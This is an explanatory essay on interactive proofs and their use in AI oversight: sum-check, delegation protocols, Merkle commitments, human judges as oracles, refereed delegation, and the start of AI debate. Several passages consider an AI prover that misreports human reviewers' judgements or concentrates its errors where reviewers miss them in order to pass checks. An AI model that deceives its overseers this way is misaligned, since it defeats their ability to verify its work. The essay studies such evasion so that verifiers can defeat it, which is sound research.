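Ann cannot tell red from green. She has two balls that look the same to her, and her friend Ben claims that one is red and the other green. Ann shows Ben the balls, then puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly. If both balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and if they repeat the test twenty times, his chance of being right every time is less than one in a million. A letter from Ben couldn't convince her in the same way, because he could write the same letter about two red balls.

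Ann needs both the questions and the coin. As Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation beforehand, which would turn the protocol into an ordinary certificate. Random choices without a conversation can speed up a check, as in Freivalds' method for matrix products, but most researchers believe that they don't expand the class of problems a verifier can check. Ben's answers would be worthless if he could see the coin, so in the protocols below the prover must commit to each answer before it learns the next challenge.

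Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). László Babai introduced a closely related kind of proof the same year, with different aims. He called the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin, and let Merlin see each of Arthur's coin tosses immediately. Ann has to hide her coin, but Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser soon showed that any protocol with secret coins can be replaced by one with public coins, with moderate overhead.

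The journal version by Goldwasser and colleagues (1989) defines zero-knowledge proofs, which convey nothing except that the claim is true. Ben's proof is an example, since Ann learns that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

### The sum-check protocol

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the sum-check protocol, which is behind most later interactive proofs. In it, a prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 60 variables there are more than 10¹⁸ settings, too many for the verifier to go through. The protocol takes one round per variable, and the verifier only has to evaluate the polynomial once, at a random point.

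This example uses the polynomial *g*(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃. When each variable is 0 or 1, *g* equals 0 if at most one variable is 1, 1 if exactly two are, and 3 if all three are. Three of the eight settings have exactly two ones and one has three, so the values of *g* add up to 3 + 3 = 6. The arithmetic is in the field of 101 elements, which are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. After each operation, we divide by 101 and keep the remainder, so 60 + 50 = 9.

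An honest run might go like this:

1. The prover claims that the total is 6. It leaves the first variable open, adds up *g* over the four settings of the other two, and sends the result. The four terms are 0, X, X and 2X + 1, so the message is 4X + 1. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6. It then picks a random number, say 10, and computes 4 × 10 + 1 = 41.
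2. With the first variable fixed at 10, the prover has to show that the sum over the other two is 41. It sends 21X + 10. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 31, which add up to 41. The verifier picks 20 and gets 430, which is 26 in this field.
3. The prover sends *g*(10, 20, X), which is 30X + 99. The values at 0 and 1 are 99 and 28, which add up to 26. The verifier picks 5 and gets 47.
4. The verifier computes *g*(10, 20, 5) = 200 + 100 + 50 = 350 by itself. This is also 47, so it accepts.

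Now suppose that the prover claims 7. It can't send 4X + 1, because the verifier would see that the two values add up to 6. It has to send some other line, such as 5X + 1, whose values 1 and 6 add up to 7. The lines 5X + 1 and 4X + 1 meet only at X = 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover has got away with it, since both lines give 1 there and it can answer honestly from then on. After any other challenge, it has a new false claim to defend. With the challenges 10, 20 and 5, the run might look like this:

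| Round | True line | Prover's line | Challenge | True value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4X + 1 | 5X + 1 | 10 | 41 | 51 |
| 2 | 21X + 10 | 31X + 10 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| 3 | 30X + 99 | 28X + 99 | 5 | 47 | 37 |

Each of the prover's lines agrees with its previous claim. For example, 31X + 10 equals 10 at X = 0 and 41 at X = 1, which add up to 51. But the prover's last line gives 37 for *g*(10, 20, 5), and the verifier rejects because it finds that the value is 47.

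As long as the prover's current claim is false, it has to send a line that differs from the true one. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges turns the false claim into a true one. A cheating prover succeeds only if it gets such a challenge in at least one of the three rounds, which happens with probability at most 1/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 3/101, or about 3%. This bound is nearly exact, since a prover that always sends a line crossing the true one succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)³, or about 2.94%.

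For a polynomial with *v* variables, each raised to at most the power *d*, the same argument gives an error of at most *vd* divided by the size of the field, because the prover's messages are polynomials of degree up to *d* and two different ones can agree at up to *d* points. According to Thaler, practical systems often use fields with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements. In the smallest of these, the prover that claims 7 would succeed with probability less than one in 10³⁸.

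The guarantee depends on three conditions. First, the prover must not know a challenge in advance. If it knew that the first challenge would be 10, it could send 89X + 60. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 7, and its value at 10 is 41, the true one, so the verifier would accept the false total. Second, the verifier has to reject messages whose degree is too high, because a polynomial of degree 100 can match 4X + 1 at 100 of the 101 points and still have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 7. Third, the field has to be larger than any total that could occur. If the total of another polynomial were 107, a prover claiming 6 would always pass, because 107 and 6 are the same number in this field.

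### Turning logic into polynomials

Many questions in logic amount to adding up a polynomial over zeros and ones. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not *y*" becomes 1 − *y*, "*y* and *z*" becomes *yz*, and "*y* or *z*" becomes *y* + *z* − *yz*.

The earlier example of a satisfiability problem had the conditions "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c". Together they become

(a + b − ab)(1 − a + ac)(1 − bc).

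This product equals 1 if an assignment meets all three conditions and 0 if it doesn't. Its sum over the eight assignments is therefore the number of solutions, which is 2. A prover can use the sum-check protocol to convince a verifier of this number.

A sum-check conversation can also convince the verifier that the number of solutions is 0. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples established a claim of this kind. For the same claim, a sum-check conversation would need at most 7,825 rounds, one for each number to be coloured. By a rough count, the prover's messages would fit in 100 megabytes, even if the arithmetic used a field large enough to represent every possible number of colourings.

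Sum-check would make the verifier's job much easier than reading Heule and his colleagues' proof, but nobody could do the prover's job. To compute its first message, the prover would have to add up the polynomial over about 2⁷⁸²⁴ colourings, and no known shortcut makes this feasible. Heule and his colleagues needed only two days because their method ruled out enormous numbers of colourings at once.

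Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE, which includes the earlier example of forcing a win in a game. The first player can force a win if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on. "For every" becomes a product of the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, and "there is" becomes the formula for "or". Each of these steps can double the polynomial's degree, so after 60 moves a single message might be too long to send. Shamir found a way to keep the degrees low, and Alexander Shen later simplified it. Because x² equals x when x is 0 or 1, Shen's version can replace higher powers of x with x without changing the polynomial's values at 0 and 1. The verifier checks each replacement in extra rounds with the prover.

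Only problems in PSPACE have interactive proofs, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through all possible conversations one at a time and calculate the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier. The class of problems with interactive proofs, called IP, is therefore exactly PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE.

The theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing power because it must solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, for which nobody knows a fast method. Thaler notes that until 2007, the prover in the general protocols was impractically slow even for problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly with very little memory.

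### Checking a circuit layer by layer

An overseer needs a doubly efficient protocol, in which the honest prover does a feasible amount of work and the verifier does far less. For some problems the sum-check protocol is enough. Suppose a prover claims to have counted the groups of three mutual friends among 1,024 people. Checking every group of three would take about 178 million steps. Thaler shows how to write the count as a sum over 30 variables, ten for each person in the group. The verifier then receives at most 90 numbers and makes roughly three passes over the table of friendships, which has about a million entries. The prover does only moderately more work than it would take to count the groups.

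*Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes a method, first published in 2008, that works for a much wider range of computations. The provers are called Muggles, after the people without magical powers in the Harry Potter books, because they no longer need the unlimited computing power of a Merlin.

The method starts from a circuit whose gates each add or multiply two numbers. The gates lie in layers, and each gate takes its inputs from the layer below. The number of gates is the circuit's size *S*, and the number of layers is its depth *D*. A small circuit might multiply 2 by 3 and 4 by 5, then add the results, 6 and 20, to get 26.

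The verifier has to test the prover's values for the middle layer without computing that layer itself. Checking a few gates at random would usually miss a single wrong value in a large layer, so the protocol turns each layer's values into a polynomial. For the values 6 and 20, this is the line 6 + 14X, which equals 6 at X = 0 and 20 at X = 1. A prover that wants the output to be 27 might claim that the second value is 21, which changes the line to 6 + 15X. In the field of 101 elements, the two lines agree only at X = 0. At X = 10, for instance, they equal 45 and 55. Checking the line at a random point therefore almost always reveals the change.

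Larger layers need polynomials in several variables, for which the Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the corresponding guarantee. If a polynomial has at least one nonzero coefficient, and the exponents in each term add up to at most *d*, then it equals zero at a random point with probability at most *d* divided by the size of the field. Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* states this as a limit on the number of zeros. For xy over the field of 101 elements, the limit is 2 × 101 = 202 of the 10,201 points, and the actual number is 201. Two different polynomials agree only where their difference is zero, so they differ at almost every point when the field is much larger than *d*.

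A layer with about a million gates becomes a polynomial in 20 variables, with *d* at most 20. If the field has 2⁶¹ elements and the prover changes one value, the new polynomial agrees with the true one on at most 20 of every 2⁶¹ points. Checking 300 random gates instead would miss the wrong one more than 99.9% of the time.

The verifier still has to find out what the true polynomial's value at the random point is. It gets this from the layer below. Number the layers from the output down and write *W*ᵢ for the polynomial of layer *i*. Let addᵢ(z, b, c) equal 1 if gate z in layer *i* adds gates b and c of the next layer, and 0 otherwise, and define multᵢ in the same way for multiplication. Then

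*W*ᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, b, c)(*W*ᵢ₊₁(b) + *W*ᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) *W*ᵢ₊₁(b) *W*ᵢ₊₁(c)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c. If z is an actual gate, every term is zero except the one for the two gates that feed it. The formula also holds when z is a random point, once one extends addᵢ and multᵢ to polynomials in the same way as the layers.

The protocol then works down the circuit:

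1. The prover sends the output. This gives the verifier a claim about the top layer's polynomial at one point.
2. The two parties run the sum-check protocol on the formula above. At the end, the verifier needs the next layer's polynomial at two random points, and the prover supplies both values.
3. The verifier merges these two claims into one. The prover sends the polynomial's values along the straight line through both points, as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that it agrees with the two supplied values, then picks a random point on the line.
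4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer until the claim concerns the inputs, which the verifier has and can check directly.

Without the merging step, the number of claims would double in every layer and reach 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 layers.

### What the protocol costs

For *n* inputs, the verifier's time grows roughly in proportion to *n* plus *D* times a fixed power of log *S*. If the circuit is shallow, the verifier does little more than read the inputs. The honest prover's time is polynomial in *S*. In the original version it was a large power of *S*, but Thaler reports that later improvements reduced it to a constant multiple of *S*.

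Evaluating a circuit with 100 layers of about 8.6 billion (2³³) gates each takes about 860 billion operations. The sum-check for each layer has 66 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each round, so the verifier receives about 20,000 numbers across all the layers, plus a few thousand for the merging steps. A program can check these far faster than it could evaluate the circuit, but a person would need weeks to answer the prover's 6,600 messages.

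The saving disappears if the computation is deep and narrow. Suppose the same 860 billion gates are arranged in 86 billion layers of ten. The verifier has to run a sum-check for every layer, and each one takes more work than evaluating the ten gates. The protocol is well suited to a weather simulation that updates millions of grid cells at once, but not to squaring a number a billion times in a row, because each step needs the result of the one before.

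Other methods work for some deep computations. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found an interactive proof for long computations that use little memory. It takes only a constant number of rounds and is also sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

The verifier also has to know how the gates connect, which addᵢ and multᵢ describe. It can't read the wiring of 860 billion gates one by one and still save any work. If the wiring follows a regular pattern, a short formula describes it. For an irregular circuit, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier process the wiring before it knows the inputs, but it can use the resulting data only once, because a second use would break soundness. To spread that work over many runs, an overseer needs a cryptographic method or a computation that applies the same small circuit to many pieces of data. For example, counting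 the customers in a database who meet some complicated condition applies the same circuit to each customer, so the verifier only has to study the circuit for one.

### Committing to a long proof

Another approach uses a written proof again, but the verifier reads only a tiny part of it. In the early 1990s, researchers showed how to rewrite any proof that a computer can check so that an error in it spreads through the whole text. The result is called a probabilistically checkable proof. A verifier can test it by reading a few random positions, and a false claim fails at least half of such tests. Forty independent tests therefore all miss a false claim with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. As before, the rewriting often uses polynomials because changing one value affects almost every point.

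The proof is even longer than the computation, so the prover can't send it all. But if the prover keeps the proof and reports what is at each requested position, it can make up answers to suit the questions. Joe Kilian solved both problems in 1992 by making the prover commit to the proof with a Merkle tree.

A Merkle tree uses a hash function, a program that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits. For a proof with four entries, the prover computes the fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of the first two fingerprints and another of the last two, and then a fingerprint of those two results. It sends the verifier only this last fingerprint, called the root. If the verifier asks for the third entry, the prover sends that entry, the fingerprint of the fourth, and the joint fingerprint of the first two. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares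 it with the one it already has.

For a proof with a trillion entries, each answer comes with 40 fingerprints, which total 1,280 bytes. If the verifier reads three positions in each of the 40 tests, the answers total about 150 kilobytes. The depth of the computation has little effect on the verifier's work.

To change an entry after sending the root, the prover would need two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than fingerprints, but with a good 256-bit hash function, finding one should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make. Soundness is therefore computational, meaning it holds only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call such a protocol an argument instead of a proof, and a succinct argument if the messages are short.

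Silvio Micali removed the need for a conversation in 1994. In his version, the prover hashes the root and uses the result to choose which positions to open, so it can send everything in one message that anyone can check later. This uses Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir's idea that a prover can't predict the output of a good hash function and so can't choose its own challenges.

However, the prover can keep trying in private. If each false proof has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing, a prover that builds a trillion slightly different ones has a good chance of finding one that passes. If the two were interacting, the verifier would notice after a few failed attempts. Non-interactive arguments therefore need a much smaller error probability, such as 2⁻¹²⁸.

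Micali's security proof also treats the hash function's outputs as truly random. Every real hash function is a fixed program, and an attacker can sometimes exploit this. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a popular argument built from the layer-by-layer protocol. For any hash function, they could construct a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false output. Their circuits contain the hash function, so the attack doesn't threaten a computation that the overseer wrote. But it is a good reason not to let an untrusted prover design the circuit, even if the circuit seems to compute the right thing.

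Chen and colleagues point out that descendants of these protocols are already in wide use. Many replace the long written proof with a commitment to a polynomial, and combine it with an interactive proof such as the layer-by-layer protocol. The main demand has come from public blockchains, where many computers have to agree on a result without each repeating the work. Developers have also proved outputs of neural networks this way, though this takes much more computation. According to Thaler, a direct implementation of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. Modern provers are fast enough for real use, but proving a result usually still takes much longer than computing it.

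### The computation has to be exact

All of these protocols start from a fully specified computation. For the company's simulation, the verifier needs the exact program and inputs. If the data centre used last year's measurements, its proof could be valid for that file but would be useless to the company. The company should therefore compute its own fingerprint of the correct input file, or keep a copy.

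The program also has to be translated into a circuit, which can change the size of the computation. Numbers in a field have no natural order, so checking whether one is larger than another requires splitting both into bits and comparing the bits. Most scientific programs also round their results. The circuit has to reproduce each rounding rule exactly, or an honest prover's answer may be rejected because its last digit differs.

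If the translation is right, the verifier can be almost certain that this program gave this output. But a step that depends on a lawyer's judgement can't be translated this way.

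## What changes when correctness depends on human judgement?

Suppose an AI system writes a contract with 10,000 passages and claims that a program would approve it after asking the company's lawyer about each one. The lawyer is the oracle, because nobody can write out the lawyer's judgement as a circuit. The goal is for the verifier to confirm the claim while asking the lawyer only a few questions.

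### Questions without an answer

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to evaluate a polynomial at a random point. It can compute *yz*, the polynomial for "*y* and *z*", for *y* = 10 and *z* = 20 as easily as for zeros and ones. But a computer stores a passage as a string of zeros and ones, so the verifier would need the lawyer to judge a "passage" whose first bit is 10 and whose second is 20, and the lawyer can judge only real passages.

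A polynomial that matches the lawyer on all real passages does exist. If passages had only two bits, *x* and *y*, and the lawyer approved all of them except (0, 1), the polynomial 1 − *y* + *xy* would match, since it equals 0 for that passage and 1 for the other three. In the field of 101 elements, its value at (10, 20) is 80. If the lawyer also approved (0, 1), the polynomial would be 1 everywhere, including at (10, 20). The verifier therefore needs all four answers to work out the value at that point. For a passage of 100 characters, or about 800 bits, it would need around 2⁸⁰⁰ answers.

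Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showed that no other single-prover method can fill this gap in general. They studied a random oracle, whose answer to each possible question is set by a coin toss and then stays fixed. For almost every such oracle, a single prover can no longer establish the answers to all problems in PSPACE.

The proof uses the question of whether an oracle gives an odd number of "yes" answers. A computer with little memory can settle this by asking the oracle every question in turn. Suppose there are a million questions and the verifier has time to ask at most 1,000. Then at least one question has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being asked. Changing the oracle's answer to that question would make an odd count even. A dishonest prover could then say exactly what the honest prover would have said for the odd count, and the verifier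 would almost never notice.

Chang and colleagues proved a similar limit for claims that something never occurs, such as the claim that no passage is unacceptable. One bad passage would refute the claim, but a single prover has no general way to show that none exists. A second prover with the opposite interest could point to any bad passage, which is roughly how debate recovers PSPACE for every oracle.

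### A rule of thumb for AI safety

A result relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. Chen and colleagues write that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute claims an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because the verifier will often depend on human judgement.

The team offers this as a heuristic, with exceptions. If a program can do all the checking, the verifier can use methods that don't relativise. For example, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum have proposed training models to prove their own answers correct, for computations that already have interactive proofs. Someone may also find a way to apply the stronger methods to human judgement. A result that relativises can still be useless in practice, for instance if no real model can do what the prover must do.

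The limits apply only while the judgement stays a black box, and the history of interactive proofs is a reason to take the exceptions seriously. Chang and colleagues recount that researchers once believed interactive proofs couldn't handle every claim in coNP, partly because they had found an oracle for which this was true. The sum-check protocol later showed that this belief was false for ordinary computations. Similarly, if the lawyer's test for one kind of passage is whether a date falls before a deadline, a programmer can write it down and the polynomial method works again for those passages.

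### Cryptography doesn't remove the limit

Succinct arguments let a verifier check a long computation with little work by assuming that the prover has limited computing power. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that this assumption isn't enough when the computation queries a random oracle. For some computations with *t* steps, the number of queries the verifier makes has to grow in proportion to *t*. This is true even if the verifier and prover exchange many rounds of messages and the verifier can spend longer on other work than the whole computation takes.

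The proof describes a simple way to cheat. Suppose that reversing any one of the oracle's 10,000 answers reverses the result. The cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but picks one question at random and reverses the oracle's answer whenever the program asks that question. The program then produces exactly the proof that an honest prover would give if the oracle had answered that way. The verifier can detect this only by asking the oracle the same question, and if it asks 100 questions, it has a 1% chance of asking that one. Cheating takes no more computing power than honesty, so assuming that the prover's computing power is limited doesn't rule it out.

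### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

The attack works because one answer can decide the result. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, which means that changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. With 10,000 answers and ε = 0.05, the output has to stay the same when any set of up to 500 answers changes.

Suppose a company's chatbot has sent 10,000 replies, and an AI system claims that a human reviewer would call at least 90% of them polite. Suppose also that whenever this claim is false, the true share is below 85%. To make a false claim look true, the system must then misreport more than 500 of the reviewer's judgements. The full definition also requires a margin when the claim is true, but the protocol's soundness depends only on the margin when the claim is false.

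The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The prover writes down every question and answer and commits to the list by sending the root of a Merkle tree.
2. It gives a succinct argument that it knows a list with this root, that the program would ask exactly these questions if it received these answers, and that the program's output would then be the claimed one.
3. The verifier picks random positions on the list. The prover opens them, the reviewer answers those questions, and the verifier rejects if any answer differs.

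Each check of a false list has more than a 5% chance of finding a wrong answer. Ninety independent checks therefore have at most a 0.95⁹⁰ chance, or about 1%, of missing every wrong answer. If each judgement takes two minutes, the checks take three hours instead of about 333. Chen and colleagues set the number of checks at 2/ε, which is 40 here. Forty checks miss a violation about 13% of the time, but a verifier can always make more, and 270 checks reduce the probability to below one in a million. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 90 would also be enough for a million replies.

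The company could also skip the prover and have the reviewer judge a random sample of replies. Telling 90% from 85% with about a 1% chance of error in each direction would take roughly 900 replies. The prover's list reduces this to 90 because the verifier only has to look for a single disagreement, not estimate a percentage.

As in the earlier protocols, the prover has to commit before it learns which positions the verifier will check. Otherwise it could put its 500 or so false judgements elsewhere. The second step also has to show that the prover *knows* a suitable list, not just that one exists, because some list that supports the false claim may well have the same root, even though nobody could find it. Kilian's protocol gives this stronger guarantee. If a prover can convince the verifier, a program that could rewind the prover and try different challenges could extract the list from it.

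### When one answer determines the next question

The first question in a contract review might be whether the document is a lease or a sale, and all the later questions might depend on the answer. A prover that lies about this one question can answer the rest truthfully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Chen and colleagues' definition of robustness counts this as a single change. The definition groups the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. An adversary may change some answers at the first level. The program then works out the next questions from the changed answers, the oracle answers them truthfully, and the adversary may change some of those answers too. The computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever the adversary makes at most εℓ changes in total, where ℓ is the number of questions.

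A review that depends on one early answer fails this test. The program could ask the first question many times and use the majority answer, but it would have to ask at least 1,001 times to withstand 500 changes. The verifier can much more easily ask the lawyer that question directly and build the answer into the program.

With a Merkle tree, the three-step protocol works the same way for questions that depend on earlier answers, because the prover commits to the whole list at once. But this protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against any prover, using an interactive proof of proximity. In such a proof, the verifier reads only a few positions of a long input and has to reject only if the input is far from every valid one.

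This version needs no commitment if all the questions are known in advance. There is only one true list, because the questions are determined by the contract and the answers by the lawyer. The verifier confirms each answer it reads with the lawyer, and uses the layer-by-layer protocol to confirm that the question was the right one.

If the questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier works backwards from the last level to the first, checking at each level that the questions it sampled follow from the answers before them. But these questions might follow from any of several lists of answers close to the true one, and the prover could switch between those lists during the conversation. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of each level at the start. The checksum is long enough that no two of these nearby lists can share it, even if the prover has unlimited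 computing power, but its length grows in proportion to the number of wrong answers it has to allow for.

The table shows how the required resources grow, leaving out logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the dependence on the permitted error. Here *n* is the length of the input, *D* is the depth of the computation and *d* is the number of levels of questions.

| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Verifier's other work |
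|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known in advance | any prover | 1/ε | *D* | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* |
| Robust, questions depend on answers | any prover | *d*/ε | *dD* | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust, either kind | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | constant | 1/ε + *n* |
| Low-degree oracle, any computation | provers with limited computing power | 1 | log *n* | *n* |

A program can handle the rounds and the other work, so the lawyer only has to answer the questions in the third column.

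### An oracle that needs only one question

In the last row of the table, robustness is no longer required, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that can be queried at any point of the field. Changing only one answer is then impossible, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point.

For example, suppose the oracle squares its input in the field of 101 elements, and the computation sends it two questions, 3 and 5. The prover commits to one polynomial for the questions and another for the answers. The question polynomial is *G*(X) = 3 + 2X, which equals 3 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1. The honest answer polynomial is the square of *G*, 9 + 12X + 4X², which equals 9 and 25 at those points. A prover trying to make the second answer 26 might commit to 9 + 13X + 4X² instead.

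The verifier picks a random point, say 10, where *G* equals 23 and the false polynomial equals 34. The verifier asks the oracle about 23, gets 24 rather than 34, and rejects. In a large field, one such question is almost always enough, however many questions the computation asked. As before, the prover also gives a succinct argument that the committed questions and answers lead to the claimed output.

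But the computation never queried the oracle at 23. If the oracle were a lawyer, 23 would stand for a string that isn't a passage, so the lawyer couldn't answer.

Chen and colleagues suggest a database as a more realistic example, because a standard construction extends any database to a polynomial. The database's owner then has to evaluate this polynomial at whatever point the verifier asks about, and answering even one such question generally requires using every entry. A trusted computer could do this for a fixed table with a billion entries. It is hard to see who would do it for the web, which changes constantly and has no single trusted host.

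A company could train a model to imitate its lawyer and use the model in place of the oracle. The model is a known program, so the verifier could use the ordinary polynomial methods. But the verifier would then be checking the model's output about the contract, which may differ from the lawyer's judgement.

### Is human judgement robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a result that would change with a few different answers doesn't mean much. This is reasonable when judging whether 10,000 replies are polite, but much less convincing for a contract. A single clause that lets the supplier triple its price can ruin an otherwise perfect contract, and a test that ignores any 500 answers would miss it. Chen and colleagues introduce their problem with a contract in which every passage has to be correct, which is not robust at all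 because one false answer changes the result. To have a 99% chance of catching one false answer among 10,000, the verifier would have to check 9,900 of them.

They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking the prover's claim. Suppose three lawyers judge each of the 10,000 passages, and the contract passes only if a majority approves every one. The prover can hide a passage that all three reject by misreporting only two of the 30,000 answers. The verifier would have to check about 27,000 answers for a 99% chance of finding at least one of those two.

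The work required depends on how many separate groups of answers could each change the outcome, and repetition leaves one such group for every passage. Complexity theorists call a refined version of this count fractional block sensitivity. Making every computation robust at ε = 0.05 through repetition would contradict the result of Barbara and colleagues. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy can help.

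The verifier also can't tell from the program alone whether a computation is robust, since this depends on the lawyer's actual answers. In the chatbot example, someone has to assume that the true share never lies between 85% and 90%. If it does, the verifier can still draw a weaker conclusion from an accepted claim. With the stated probability of error, the claim is either true or could be made true by changing at most 5% of the reviewer's answers.

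In the theory, an honest prover can get all 10,000 answers from the oracle. A real AI system would have to predict most of them, because asking the lawyer would defeat the purpose. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, it passes 90 checks in a row only about 40% of the time. If the verifier instead makes 400 checks and allows up to ten disagreements, this prover passes more than 99% of the time, while one with 5% false answers passes about 1% of the time. The lawyer then has to make roughly four times as many judgements.

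All of this is still theoretical, as Chen and colleagues report no experiments and leave finding realistic tasks that satisfy their assumption to future work. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation, so someone has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. They leave open how to design a protocol for a task that nobody knows how to break down into questions.

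### Errors that people share

A lawyer may judge the same passage differently from one day to the next. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore models a person as an oracle whose answer to each question is random, with some answers more likely than others. It distinguishes this noise, which a program can reduce by repeating the question, from systematic error.

Suppose each lawyer misjudges 10% of passages. On average, one lawyer makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 passages, twice what a computation with ε = 0.05 has to tolerate. If nine lawyers judge every passage and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only about nine of them. But if the mistakes come from a trick that all nine lawyers learned to overlook, the majority is still wrong on 1,000. Spot checks won't reveal this, because the lawyers make the same mistake when the verifier asks them.

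Independence is a poor assumption when an AI system chooses what people see. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI agents that do alignment research, but its argument also applies to a model trained to write contracts that lawyers approve. This can happen even if the program's question about each passage is exactly right, because the model wrote the passages.

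People can also share errors that a prover did not cause. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, so a reviewer who sees the prover's answer before giving their own may be more likely to agree with it. The verifier can avoid this by hiding the prover's answer until the reviewer has decided. It can also mix in passages with known traps to estimate how often reviewers miss them, though this covers only the kinds of trap somebody has already thought of.

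## How can two opposed systems let a weak judge decide?

The verifier in the last section had to show the lawyer 9,900 passages to have a 99% chance of finding one false answer among 10,000. It had to search blindly because the only party that knew which answer was false benefited from hiding it. A rival system that benefits from exposing the false answer can point to it, so the lawyer has to read only one passage.

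### Two servers and a referee

The same idea works for ordinary computations. Suppose a company sends a program to two competing data centres. If their results agree, it accepts them. If not, it has to find out which one is wrong without repeating the whole run. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) described a general method, called refereed delegation, that finds the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. In this example, the company acts as the referee.

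The state of a program is everything in its memory at a given moment. Suppose the run has 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576. The servers start from the same state and end in different ones, so there must be a step that both begin in the same state and finish in different ones. The referee finds it by binary search:

1. Both servers send a fingerprint of their state after the middle step, number 524,288. The fingerprint is the root of a Merkle tree built over the memory.
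2. If the fingerprints match, the referee continues with the second half of the run. If they differ, it continues with the first half.
3. After 20 such rounds, only one step is left. The referee redoes that step and compares the result with what each server claimed.

Suppose one server cheats at step 700,000 and its states stay wrong from then on. The servers' fingerprints match after step 524,288, differ after 786,432, match after 655,360 and differ after 720,896. Sixteen rounds later, the servers agree about the state after step 699,999 and disagree about the state after step 700,000. By then the referee has compared 40 fingerprints, or 1,280 bytes. It doesn't need the whole memory, because one step uses only a few memory cells, which the servers can open from the Merkle tree. A run of a trillion steps would take 40 rounds.

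Whatever fingerprints the cheating server sends, the referee always keeps a stretch of the run where the servers agree on the start and dispute the end. The search therefore ends at a step that at least one of them got wrong. An honest server never gets a step wrong, so the referee never blames it.

The method also works for deep, narrow computations, which the layer-by-layer protocol handled poorly. If the two servers disagree about the result of squaring a number a billion times, the referee can settle the dispute in 30 rounds. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, reports a prototype called Quin that ran ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. But the company pays for the work twice, and the guarantee is weaker than soundness against any prover. If both servers return the same false result, nobody starts a dispute. If they return different false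 results, the referee catches one server but may accept the other's result.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to neural networks. Redoing a whole training step would be too much for a weak referee, so their version narrows the dispute to one training step and then to a single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication, where the servers' results differ. They estimate that checking this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Honest servers must also produce results that match to the last bit, but different graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders and therefore round differently. Arun and colleagues fixed the order, which added about 60% to the running time of a small Llama language model. Even so, their total overhead was less than tenfold, while they estimate that a cryptographic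 proof would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) shows that two competing provers, one of them honest, can also help a learner assess a black-box model much more accurately and efficiently.

### The debate game

In 2018, three researchers at OpenAI proposed a similar contest for questions that only people can judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game between two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob:

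1. Both see a question and state an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who made the most true and useful statements. One debater's win is the other's loss.

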